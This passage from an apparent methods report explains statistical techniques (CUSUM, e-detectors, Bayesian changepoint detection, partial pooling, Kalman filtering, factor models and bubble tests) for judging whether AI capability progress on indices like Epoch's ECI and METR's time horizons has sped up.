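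This protection makes late changes slow to detect, because the sum includes all the readings from before the change. In the earlier example, a doubling takes about seven quarters to cross the boundary if it begins immediately after the three-year calibration period, and about twelve if it begins seven years later. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) address this with tests that use a moving window of recent data. In their simulations, these tests compare favourably with the coefficient-based test of Chu and colleagues when the change comes late.

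All these procedures need a calibration period that the analyst knows or assumes to be free of breaks. *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020) states this requirement for its own procedure, which allows correlated errors. For Epoch's index, calibration can't start before the apparent break in 2024, and only thirteen records have appeared since September of that year. The false-alarm guarantee holds exactly only for long calibration periods, so with so few records an analyst should check the boundary by simulation.

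### Confidence sequences and e-detectors

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each reading, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An analyst can look as often as desired and stop at any time. For the average of n independent normal readings with a known standard deviation σ, one such sequence extends either side of the observed average by

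(σ/n)·√((n + ρ)·ln((n + ρ)/(ρα²)))

where α is 0.05 and ρ is any positive number chosen in advance, which determines when the intervals are narrowest relative to ordinary ones.

Suppose a company announces a new training method, and the analyst starts a sequence that day with σ = 2 and ρ = 4. After four quarters, the interval extends 3.7 points either side of the average, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary interval. If the gains average 7.5 points, this is the first interval that excludes the old rate of 3.75. An ordinary interval would exclude it after two quarters, but its error rate doesn't account for repeated checks. The analyst needs to know when to start the sequence but doesn't have to guess the new rate.

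E-detectors don't need a starting date. They are built from e-processes, which work like the running total of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes bets that are fair or unfavourable if nothing has changed. In that case, the expected total is at most 1 whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop, so a large total is evidence of a change. A likelihood ratio is one kind of e-process. An e-detector starts a new e-process at every possible change date and combines them, either adding them, as Shiryaev–Roberts does, or taking the largest, as CUSUM does. If the alarm threshold is γ, the average run length is at least γ.

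Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove this for any number of observations and without assuming a particular noise distribution. They also give explicit upper bounds on the worst average delay. When the new rate is unknown, the analyst can average several e-detectors, each tuned to a different change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds.

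A simple version would suit record scores, because a record can't fall and quarterly gains are therefore never negative. If the expected gain is at most 3.75 points, then the gain divided by 3.75 has an expected value of at most 1 and is a valid bet. The score becomes

R = (1 + R)·(gain/3.75)

with an alarm at 40 for a run length of at least ten years. After the five quarters in the earlier table, R is 24, and a gain of 6 points in the next quarter would set off the alarm. If every gain were exactly 7.5 from the start, this version would take five quarters to raise an alarm. The normal-distribution version of Shiryaev–Roberts would take three. The extra two quarters are the cost of not assuming a shape for the noise.

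The guarantee still requires the expected gain to be at most 3.75 whatever happened before, and record scores may not meet that condition. After a long pause, several developers may have better models nearly ready, so the next gain could be unusually large even though the underlying rate has not changed. Quarters without a record also reset R to zero, which would delay an alarm if releases were irregular.

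## How should each new model change an estimate of the trend?

Each new model should multiply the odds that progress has sped up by its likelihood ratio. On an index about as noisy as Epoch's, a typical quarter of progress at twice the old rate multiplies the odds by about 6, so a forecaster who began at 10% needs two or three such quarters to be fairly confident. A monitor like CUSUM only determines whether to raise an alarm. Bayesian methods give a probability, but the analyst must state before seeing the data how likely a speed-up is and how large it might be.

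### Updating quarter by quarter

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster's odds are called prior odds before a reading and posterior odds after it. Suppose again that an index gains an average of 3.75 points a quarter, or 7.5 if the rate has doubled, with a standard deviation of 2. A gain of 7.5 points then has a likelihood ratio of 5.8 in favor of doubling. If the forecaster starts with a 10% probability that the rate has doubled, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 5.8 gives posterior odds of 0.64 to 1, or a probability of 39%, and a second gain of 7.5 points raises the probability to 79%.

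| Prior probability of a doubled rate | After one quarter | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 25% | 66% |
| 10% | 39% | 79% | 96% |
| 50% | 85% | 97% | 99% |

A forecaster who starts at 1% needs about 1.4 more typical quarters than one who starts at 10% to reach the same probability. *Bayesian framework* reproduces a scale by Kass and Raftery on which a ratio of 3 to 20 is "positive" evidence and one of 20 to 150 is "strong". Two typical quarters give a ratio of 34, which is strong evidence but raises the first forecaster's probability from 1% to only 25%.

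Gains vary from quarter to quarter. Even if the rate has doubled, about one quarter in six brings a gain closer to the old rate, which lowers the estimated probability of a doubling. After two quarters at the doubled rate, the forecaster who started at 10% has an 80% chance of having an estimate between 11% and 99%. If the rate has not changed, two quarters raise that forecaster's estimate to 79% or more only 0.4% of the time.

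The likelihood ratio also shrinks quickly as measurement gets worse. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of the ECI in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95%, near the ceiling, implies 176, give or take 4. If quarterly gains had a standard deviation of 4 points, a typical quarter at the doubled rate would raise the probability of a doubling from 10% to only 15%.

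Time horizons can be even less informative. *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for METR's 4.8-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If the doubling time had fallen from four months to two months, and a model were measured this imprecisely three months later, the typical likelihood ratio would be only 1.4. That would raise the probability of a change in trend from 10% to 14%. Comparisons between models may be more precise, since part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share.

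Forecasters can't solve the problem by multiplying the ratios from several indicators. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations depend heavily on a few sources. If two indices each give a ratio of 5.8 for the same quarter and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 34. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined ratio is 7, slightly more than the 5.8 from one index.

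### What one surprising model can prove

With normal errors, a single extraordinary gain is overwhelming evidence for the doubled rate. A 15-point quarter has a likelihood ratio of about 6,600 in its favour, even though such a gain would be extremely unlikely at either rate. It is often more sensible to conclude that something else happened, such as a faulty benchmark or a one-off jump.

Heavy-tailed noise, such as a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, allows for this. That distribution looks much like a normal curve in the middle but produces far more outliers. With a scale of 2, a gain of 7.5 points has a ratio of 4.8, close to the value under normal noise. The ratio peaks at 9.6 for a gain of about 10 points, then falls to 5.5 for a gain of 15 and 3.4 for a gain of 20. Because of that peak, no single quarter can raise a 10% prior above 52%.

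With normal noise, only the total gain matters, so gains of 15 and 0 raise a 10% prior to 79%, just as two gains of 7.5 do. With the t distribution, how the total is split also matters. Two gains of 7.5 raise the prior to 72%, but a gain of 15 followed by 0 lowers it to 6%.

It is unclear how heavy the tails are in AI data. In an unreviewed extension of Moss's analysis of METR's data, Korenblit examined how much people's times on the same task differ. A t distribution predicted held-out times much better than a log-normal one, and the excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers that is zero for normal data, was 8.2. These results describe human times, so they are only indirect evidence about errors in model scores. Still, an analyst who assumes normal noise should check whether the conclusion holds without the most surprising model.

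### Online changepoint detection

The two-rate calculation assumes that the forecaster knows when the rate would have changed and what it would have become. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, drop both assumptions. Their method tracks the run length, which is the number of readings since the last change. It assigns a probability to every possible run length and updates all of them with each new reading:

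1. For each run length, predict the new reading using only the data from that run, and note the probability density of what actually arrived.
2. Multiply the weight of each run length by that density and by 1 − H, and increase the run length by one. H is the hazard rate, the probability of a change at each step.
3. Multiply each weight by its density and by H, and add the results together. The sum is the weight of a run length of zero, meaning that a new run begins.
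4. Divide every weight by their total, so that they become probabilities.

The forecast for the next reading averages the forecasts from all the run lengths, weighted by each run length's probability. The forecast moves gradually towards a new rate as evidence builds, so the analyst never has to declare a break.

The table applies the method to the five invented gains that triggered the CUSUM alarm earlier, where the true rate doubles after the third quarter. The old rate is 3.75. After a change, the new rate is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 3.75, so it may be faster or slower.

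| Quarter | Gain | Probability of a change so far, H = 1/40 | Probability of a change so far, H = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4% | 18% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3% | 17% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 8% | 36% |
| 5 | 8.6 | 44% | 84% |

CUSUM raised its alarm in quarter 5, but with the lower hazard rate a change is still slightly less likely than not. These results are compatible because the CUSUM threshold sets the false alarm rate, regardless of how probable a change is. The forecasts for quarter 6 are 5.1 points with the lower hazard rate and 6.0 with the higher one, so they differ less than the probabilities do.

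Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters before and after a change are unrelated. That is reasonable for gains but not for scores, where a new trend line usually has to start where the old one ends. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, handle joined lines by allowing at most one change. They also point out that if an analyst would have stopped monitoring after detecting a change, the fact that they are still monitoring makes an early change less likely, because there would have been more time to detect it. They therefore hold the prior probability of a past change constant and spread it over the possible dates. If they spread it evenly, their test closely resembles Shiryaev–Roberts.

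### What the hazard rate asserts

A constant hazard rate of 1/40 a quarter means that the trend changes once every ten years on average, and that a change is equally likely whether the last one was recent or long ago. Adams and MacKay used constant rates of one change per 250 trading days for the Dow Jones index and one per 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats the hazard rate as a control for sensitivity. That works for an alarm, but the output is a credible probability only if the hazard rate reflects a credible belief about how often trends break.

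AI data provide very little evidence about how often the trend breaks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports one break in roughly four years. Even if that break is certain, the 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from one break every 78 years to one every ten months. An analyst can assign prior weights to several hazard rates and update those weights too. In the example, the five gains favour the higher hazard rate by 2 to 1, so someone who began with equal weights would put the probability of a change at about 70%.

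The hazard rate also determines how many breaks an analyst expects in a finished series. Over 16 quarters, a rate of 1/40 gives a 67% chance of no break and a 6% chance of two or more. At a rate of 1/8, those chances are 12% and 61%.

Offline models put a prior on the number and dates of the breaks and analyse the whole series at once, so later readings help date earlier changes. *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (2026) applies such a model to the yearly gains in a record series. It lets the average gain and the spread of the gains change on different dates, since progress can become more erratic without becoming faster. Analysts of AI progress also need to separate these two changes, because irregular releases make record scores uneven.

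The analysis must include the possibility that no break occurred. *Bayesian Changepoint Detection for Smart Sensing of Battery Degradation* (2026) fits one change of slope to each of 14 battery cells and finds, for every cell, a probability above 0.9 that the later slope is larger. The model assumes that a break exists, so that probability describes only the direction of the change.

### Pooling laboratories

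An analyst who suspects that one laboratory has sped up may have only a handful of its models to go on. A hierarchical model supplements them with data from other laboratories. It gives each laboratory its own rate of progress but assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, usually a normal one with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a line through one laboratory's scores has slope b and standard error s, the combined estimate is

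μ + w·(b − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

This is called partial pooling, since the estimate lies between the laboratory's own slope and the average.

Suppose μ is 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024, and τ is 3 points a year. A laboratory has released four models, four months apart, and a line fitted to their scores rises 28 points a year. If each score has an error of 2 points, the slope has a standard error of 2.7. The weight w on the laboratory's own slope is then 0.56, and the pooled estimate is 22 points a year. If the laboratory had released twelve models at the same intervals, with the same fitted slope, the weight would be 0.97 and the estimate almost 28.

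Pooling helps if laboratories' rates really differ by about 3 points a year, because it cuts the typical error of a four-model slope from 2.7 points to 2. But if this laboratory's rate has doubled to 28, the pooled estimate has a 90% interval of about 18 to 25, which excludes the true rate. The speed-up can also raise the estimates for other laboratories. If μ is estimated from three such laboratories, with slopes of 14, 14 and 28, the pooled slopes are 16, 16 and 24, so the industry appears to be moving a little faster and the laboratory that doubled its rate looks less unusual.

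The pooled estimate depends heavily on τ, the standard deviation of the true slopes across laboratories, and there are too few frontier laboratories to estimate τ well. Even with three perfectly measured slopes, the 90% interval for τ runs from 0.6 to 4.4 times their observed standard deviation. A heavy-tailed common distribution would pull an exceptional laboratory's estimated slope less toward the average. The unpooled estimate is also worth reporting, particularly if the question is whether one laboratory is progressing faster than the rest.

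Partial pooling has a good record in AI evaluation where the units are similar. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) chose a model that pooled five laboratory tasks because it predicted held-out results better than one that treated them separately. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a framework called HiBayES for evaluations, including those with 20 or fewer data points.

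METR's standard method estimates separately for each AI model how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that predictions for unseen families of tasks kept improving as these slopes were pulled towards their average, up to complete pooling, where every model has the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope did better on 11 of the 12 measures of predictive accuracy. However, these slopes describe success rates, not progress over time, and predictions that are good for the average model can still be far off for an exceptional one.

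### Published Bayesian models

Few published Bayesian models test for a break directly. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but did not fit a broken line. Korenblit did, and found a break in early 2024 at which the slope of ability rose from 0.41 to 3.14. This is a nearly eightfold increase, compared with 1.85-fold in Epoch's index. The broken line received 64% of the "stacking weight" against a straight one. Stacking weights are chosen so that the combined models best predict held-out data, so 64% is not the probability of a break. Korenblit calls the result a lean because the two models fit almost equally well.

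*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces Epoch's single score with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities (long tasks that models work through step by step) and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker, human or AI, has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs produced different sets of skills, so the developers added two priors. One requires human experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill. The other favors estimates in which each release in a model family improves on its predecessor, with larger gains after longer gaps between releases.

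With both priors, all ten runs agreed on the four skills, and the model predicted held-out scores better than without the priors. But four of the runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six. On agentic capabilities, the six runs have AI passing committees of experts in mid-2027, while the four have it passing every human group soon after August 2026.

The prior on release families is sensible for ranking models, but it makes acceleration harder to detect. Suppose the prior for a new model's gain has a mean of 3.75 points and a standard deviation of 2, while the estimate from its few scores is 7.5, with a standard deviation of 4. The combined estimate is 4.5, so a doubled rate looks like a 20% increase. A trend fitted to these estimates therefore partly reflects the prior. It is safer to estimate the possible break jointly with the scores, so that the expected gain can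 change.

Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a report of 4 November 2026 by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry that moves the ECI, a public index, to a Bayesian model. The change is meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. The published estimates of the 2024 break predate it, so they need to be re-estimated from the new scores.

### Do the priors decide the answer?

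Critics of Bayesian methods object that the prior determines the answer when a series is short, and they are often right. The next table shows the probability that the rate changed, given two gains averaging 7.5 points, under different priors on whether it changed and by how much.

| Prior on the size of the change | Bayes factor | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly a doubling | 34 | 25% | 79% | 97% |
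| Normal around zero, standard deviation 3.75 | 7.7 | 7% | 46% | 88% |
| Normal around zero, standard deviation 37.5 | 1.3 | 1% | 12% | 56% |

The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio averaged over the prior on the size of the change. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on implausibly large changes, such as a gain of 40 points a quarter, that fit the data poorly. This lowers the Bayes factor for any change at all. Yang and colleagues note that the prior on the change can't be infinitely wide, and that its shape affects which changes the method can detect.

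The usual reply is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the prior matters by repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors and reporting the range. Here, widening the prior tenfold divides the Bayes factor by about six however long the series is. One more typical quarter of data makes up for that, so little extra data would settle the disagreement. Non-Bayesian tests also require such choices, since their results depend on the start date, the margins of the search and the alarm threshold.

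The reply works only if analysts do the sensitivity analysis. Moss did not, though he expected the priors to matter little for the fit because METR has many task results. Priors matter far more for long-range forecasts. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that the timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group, is highly sensitive to how sharply time horizons will curve upwards, for which there is little data. A sensitivity analysis also covers only the alternatives the analyst thinks to try, and assumptions about noise can matter as much as the priors.

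Analysts can also report the prior probability above which the data make a break more likely than not. For the 2024 break in Epoch's index, the approximate Bayes factor was 5.7, which puts that threshold at about 15%. A prior probability of 5% would rise to about 23%.

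## Can one hidden rate of progress be estimated from many indicators?

An analyst can in principle estimate one hidden rate of progress from many patchy indicators, as economists already do for GDP. But the AI data series are too short to show how much the rate itself varies, so the analyst has to assume a value for this. And although benchmark scores mostly reflect one common ability, they may not speed up together. Nobody appears to have published a model of this kind for AI progress.

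### A rate that drifts

Most of the methods described so far treat acceleration as an event with a date. The local linear trend model lets the rate change a little all the time:

score = level + noise

next level = level + rate

next rate = rate + drift

The analyst sees only the scores. Noise and drift are independent random numbers with a mean of zero. Noise affects a single score, while each drift changes the rate permanently. If the drift is always zero, the model reduces to a straight line plus noise.

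The Kalman filter, an algorithm that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates the level and the rate after each reading. Suppose an index stands at an estimated 150 and is rising by 3.75 points a quarter, or 15 a year. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the drift one of 0.5 points a quarter, so the annual rate typically wanders by about 4 points over a year. One step of the filter then goes as follows:

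1. Forecast the next level, which is 150 + 3.75 = 153.75. After a long run of readings, this forecast has a variance of 4.17. Its covariance with the rate is 1.43, because a level above the forecast suggests that the rate is higher too.
2. Compare the forecast with the new reading. If the reading is 157.5, the surprise is 3.75 points. The variance of the surprise is 4.17 from the forecast plus 4 from the noise, or 8.17.
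3. Move the level by 4.17/8.17, or 51%, of the surprise, to 155.7. Move the rate by 1.43/8.17, or 17%, of the surprise, to 4.4 points a quarter, which is 17.6 a year.

If the true rate has doubled to 30 points a year, the estimate rises on average to 21 after the second quarter, 24 after the third and 27 after the fourth. How quickly the estimate responds depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. In the table, the noise stays at 2 points and the drift varies.

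| Standard deviation of the drift, per quarter | Share of a surprise added to the rate | Estimated rate one year after a doubling from 15 to 30 | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 27 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 48% | 31 | 10 |

With a small drift, the filter's estimate takes years to reflect a doubling in the rate of progress. A large drift shortens the delay to two quarters at most but makes the estimates too noisy to distinguish 15 points a year from 30. At the middle setting, an estimate of 14 points a year, the frontier's rate since September 2024, would have a 90% interval of about 8 to 20. Fitting a straight line to the same scores gives a narrower interval, mainly because it assumes a constant rate.

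The model suits a gradual acceleration better than an abrupt one. At the middle setting, a doubling within one quarter is a drift of 7.5 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model, so the estimate spreads the change over several quarters. Gradual drift may be more realistic than a single break if AI systems take over research work bit by bit.

### Estimates at the time and in hindsight

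The filter estimates the rate at each point using only the readings available at the time. A second calculation, the smoother, re-estimates every past rate using later readings as well. At the middle setting, this cuts the standard error of the rate from 3.4 points a year to 1.7.

The two estimates can differ considerably for the same quarter. For the first quarter after the doubling, the filter's estimate at the time is 17.6 points a year on average, and the smoother later raises it to 24. The smoother gives 21 for the quarter before the doubling, when the true rate was still 15, because it averages across quarters on either side. A chart of smoothed rates therefore makes an abrupt acceleration look gradual and appear to start earlier than it did.

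Testing how soon a method would have given warning requires the filtered estimates and the scores as they stood at the time, before Epoch AI's later refits of the index changed them.

### Why the drift often comes out as zero

Analysts usually estimate the size of the drift by choosing the value that makes the observed series most probable. In short series this estimate is often exactly zero, which statisticians call the pile-up problem. Stock and Watson (1998) describe it in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* as a large point mass at zero in the estimate's distribution.

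It happens because a variance can't be negative. A drifting rate leaves slow waves in the quarterly gains, but pure noise also produces some. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide to replicating the paper, points out that if the waves in a sample happen to be smaller than noise alone would produce on average, the best-fitting drift variance would be below zero. The estimate then stops at zero.

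The first reasoning models appeared about eight quarters ago. With eight quarterly gains whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard likelihood method estimates the drift in the rate as zero about 63% of the time when there is no drift, and about 56% of the time when the rate drifts by 0.5 points a quarter. Because these percentages are so close, an estimate of zero is almost no evidence that the rate is steady. With ten years of data, the chance of estimating the same drift as zero falls to about one in six.

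The filter uses this estimate, so if the drift is wrongly estimated as zero, the model treats the rate as constant, gives each new surprise less weight than the last and produces an interval that is too narrow. An analyst could easily mistake this result for evidence that progress has not sped up.

Stock and Watson's remedy starts with a test of whether the rate is stable. The test statistic tends to be larger when the true drift is larger. They work out the statistic's distribution for each possible drift, then choose the drift for which the observed value would be the median. The resulting estimate is too high as often as it is too low, and the same distributions provide a confidence interval. Stock and Watson report that the choice of method changed the conclusion for postwar American output per head. Maximum likelihood implied that trend growth had not changed, while the upper range of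 the new estimates implied that annual growth had fallen by 0.9 percentage points since the 1950s.

Median-unbiased estimation can't make up for the information missing from a short series. When the true drift is zero, the estimate is also zero half the time, and the theory behind the method holds for long series. There have been only thirteen frontier records since September 2024, so it is more honest to report the estimated rate under several assumed drifts, as in the table above.

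### How economists combine many indicators

A single series may be too short, but several series that reflect the same underlying progress could make up for some of that. Economists use dynamic factor models for this purpose. For indicator i at time t, the simplest version is

x_i(t) = a_i + λ_i·f(t) + e_i(t)

The common factor f is the hidden state of the economy, the loading λ_i sets how strongly an indicator responds to it, and e_i is movement specific to that indicator. Another equation describes how f changes over time, and the Kalman filter estimates f from all the indicators. Stock and Watson used this type of model in 1988 to build an index of economic activity from several monthly series. For AI, the factor could be a level that follows a local linear trend, with the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and other measures as indicators. The slope of the factor would be the hidden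 rate of progress.

Central banks use such models for nowcasting, or estimating the current value of a figure that statisticians have not yet published. Quarterly GDP figures come out weeks after the quarter ends, while surveys, employment counts and production data arrive on different days each month. The latest rows of the data table are therefore partly empty, a pattern that Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007) call a "jagged edge" in *Nowcasting*. If an indicator has no value for a month, the filter skips the update for that indicator and carries the forecast forward. Combining monthly and quarterly data takes little extra work, because GDP growth for a quarter can enter the model as a combination of three hidden monthly rates.

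Each new release changes the nowcast only to the extent that it differs from what the model predicted. *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (2005) divides the effect of a release into a part due to its early arrival and a part due to its economic content. An indicator can therefore have a large effect on the nowcast because it comes out first.

The same would happen with AI releases. Suppose METR measures a new model in the example above and its horizon is half a doubling above the forecast. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling, the surprise is 2.5 points. If the measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, the filter adds 14% of the surprise to the quarterly rate, which raises the annual rate by 1.4 points. If an ECI score for the same model arrives soon afterwards, the filter adds only 13% of any further surprise to the rate, instead of the 17% it would have added without the METR result.

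That calculation assumes the two errors are independent, but both scores will be high if the model is unusually strong for its date. A sound version needs a separate term for how far each model lies above or below the trend.

### How AI data differ from economic data

Nowcasting models handle the staggered releases, gaps and revisions found in AI data well. However, economists can estimate these models' loadings and drifts from decades of monthly figures that cover several recessions, whereas AI indicators cover only a few years and perhaps one change of pace.

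AI benchmarks also lack fixed definitions. A statistical office that changes how it measures industrial production usually publishes overlapping figures or revises the old ones. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models and fall out of use. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks but could fill only 42% of the table, because laboratories rarely run old tests on new models and the new tests did not exist when the old models were released. A benchmark's loading also shrinks as scores approach the maximum, and the ECI's S-curve corrects for only part of this.

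Gaps in AI data are also more likely to depend on progress itself. Statistical agencies publish GDP on a fixed schedule whether the economy is doing well or badly, but AI companies choose when to release a model and often which results to publish with it. If a company releases a model only when it beats its rivals, a quarter without a release is evidence that the company had no such model ready. A filter that skips the quarter ignores that evidence and may overestimate the rate of progress.

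### What a model of time would add to the ECI

The ECI has a common factor but no dynamics, because Ho and colleagues estimate each model's capability without using dates and only then fit a trend. The time horizon works the same way. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is a finding about the data rather than a product of the method.

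A joint statistical model would estimate AI systems' capabilities and the trend together. It could use every system from the leading laboratories, which would reduce the bias from selecting record scores that were partly due to luck. It would also give poorly tested systems less influence on the estimated rate, and update the rate whenever a new score arrived. Estimating capabilities first and then fitting the trend can achieve some of this, since Epoch's prediction intervals already allow for the uncertainty of the scores.

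A joint model requires assumptions about how the rate of progress drifts and how widely individual AI models scatter around the trend. Its capability estimates would also no longer be independent of time, because the filter pulls the estimate for a poorly tested AI model towards the forecast, much as the prior on release families does. An analyst who uses a joint model should still publish the scores estimated without dates, to show how much of the pattern was present before the joint model was applied.

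The closest published work is the Bayesian refit of METR's data with four smooth trends, and Korenblit's version with a break. Both use dates, but they rely on one set of tasks and give each trend a fixed shape instead of letting the rate drift. The factor models of benchmark scores combine many indicators, but they describe differences between AI models and have no equation for how the factor changes over time.

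### Is one factor enough?

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These figures overstate how similar the benchmarks are, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes. Scores on two otherwise unrelated tests would still correlate if both had risen since 2022.

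Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives every listed benchmark a positive weight. The second component is barely larger than one that random data of the same shape would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect how fast a company appears to be improving. Epoch filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look a little more consistent than they are.

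A fairer check removes the time trend before looking for factors. Krakauer did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did it for 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on twelve benchmarks.

| | Krakauer | Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| First factor's share of the variance | 90% | 74.5% |
| Share after removing the effect of release date | 77% | 59.6% |
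| Factors that the data support after that | 1 | 1 |

The shares are not comparable across the columns because Krakauer divides by the total variance, while Zhu divides by only the variance that three extracted factors explain. In both analyses, a strong common factor remains among models of the same age. The size of the fall is uncertain. Zhu estimates a fall of 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 to a rise of 5.3.

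Zhu then tested whether extra factors improve prediction, even though the usual rule keeps only one. He hid each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with tree-based methods, which predicted less well overall. One number therefore captures most, but not all, of the differences between models. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found one, three and eight factors, and he attributes the disagreement partly to their different rules for deciding how many to keep.

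A second factor may be growing. On four older benchmarks, Krakauer's first component explains 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models since September 2024. The second figure is very weak evidence, because four models can produce at most three components, whose sizes must add up to 4 here, so a second component above the usual threshold of 1 is easy to get by chance. Those benchmarks were also close to their ceilings by then, so the remaining differences between models are mostly noise. Krakauer also applied a CUSUM test, adding models in order of release, and found a significant change in early 2024. But as Krakauer acknowledges, successive points in that series share all but one of their models, so the p-value of 0.004 is not reliable.

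An apparent second factor can also come from fitting the wrong curve. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec examined the errors left over from METR's fit and found groups of AI models whose errors were correlated, and similar groups of tasks. He then fitted a different curve, based on the idea that a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. With this curve, the groups of correlated models disappeared, but the groups of correlated tasks remained.

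Even if a single factor fit the scores perfectly, that would not prove that there is a single rate of progress. Suppose two abilities both climb by 10 points a year for four and a half years, and then one doubles its pace for six months. Quarterly readings of the two abilities over the five years have a correlation of 0.998, and the first component explains 99.9% of the variance. Both statistics mostly reflect the long period of shared growth, so they hide the recent difference in pace, which is what matters for detecting acceleration.

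A better test would check whether, when mathematics scores rise faster than their old trend predicted, scores for other kinds of work also beat their own trends in the same quarters. The evidence from 2024 is mixed, since WeirdML V2, which has a short early history, did not speed up when Epoch's other three measures did. If fields change pace separately, a single latent rate is an average that depends on which benchmarks are in the data. An analyst could give each field its own rate and pull these rates partway towards a common one, as in the pooling of laboratories, but would then have to estimate more rates from the same few years of scores.

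## Do tests for financial bubbles carry over to AI data?

Tests for financial bubbles only partly carry over to AI data. They detect growth that keeps getting faster, which some forecasters expect of AI. But economists designed them for long, evenly spaced price series with little underlying trend, and AI series are short, unevenly spaced and steeply rising. Nobody appears to have applied the tests to AI capability scores. The nearest work, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), describes how to apply them to AI stocks and valuations.

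### Explosive roots

The tests start from this equation:

y(t) = μ + ρ·y(t−1) + error

Here y is the logarithm of a quantity such as a share price or a time horizon. If ρ = 1, y rises by μ on average at each step, so the quantity grows exponentially at a steady average rate and shocks have permanent effects. If ρ is above 1, which economists call an explosive root, each gain in y is on average ρ times the previous one, so growth is superexponential. The table leaves out random errors and shows a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles in the first step.

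| Step | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 25 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 69 hours |

With ρ = 1.1, the doubling time shrinks by about 9% at each step, but the horizon never becomes infinite, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would. Changing the units from hours to minutes changes μ but not ρ.

Subtracting y(t−1) from both sides gives an equation for the gain, Δy = μ + β·y(t−1) + error, where β = ρ − 1. Analysts often add a few earlier gains to the equation to allow for short-run correlation. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error. In an ordinary unit-root test, a value far below zero suggests that shocks fade. Bubble tests are right-tailed, so the evidence for a bubble is a value far above the usual range.

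### Searching over windows

A single test on the whole series can miss a bubble that bursts, because a boom followed by a crash looks like a series returning to its average. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, therefore repeat the test on a window that starts at the first observation and grows by one observation at a time. The supremum ADF test, or SADF, uses the largest ADF statistic from these windows. The analyst compares it with the largest statistic from each of many simulated random walks, which corrects for having picked the largest of many results.

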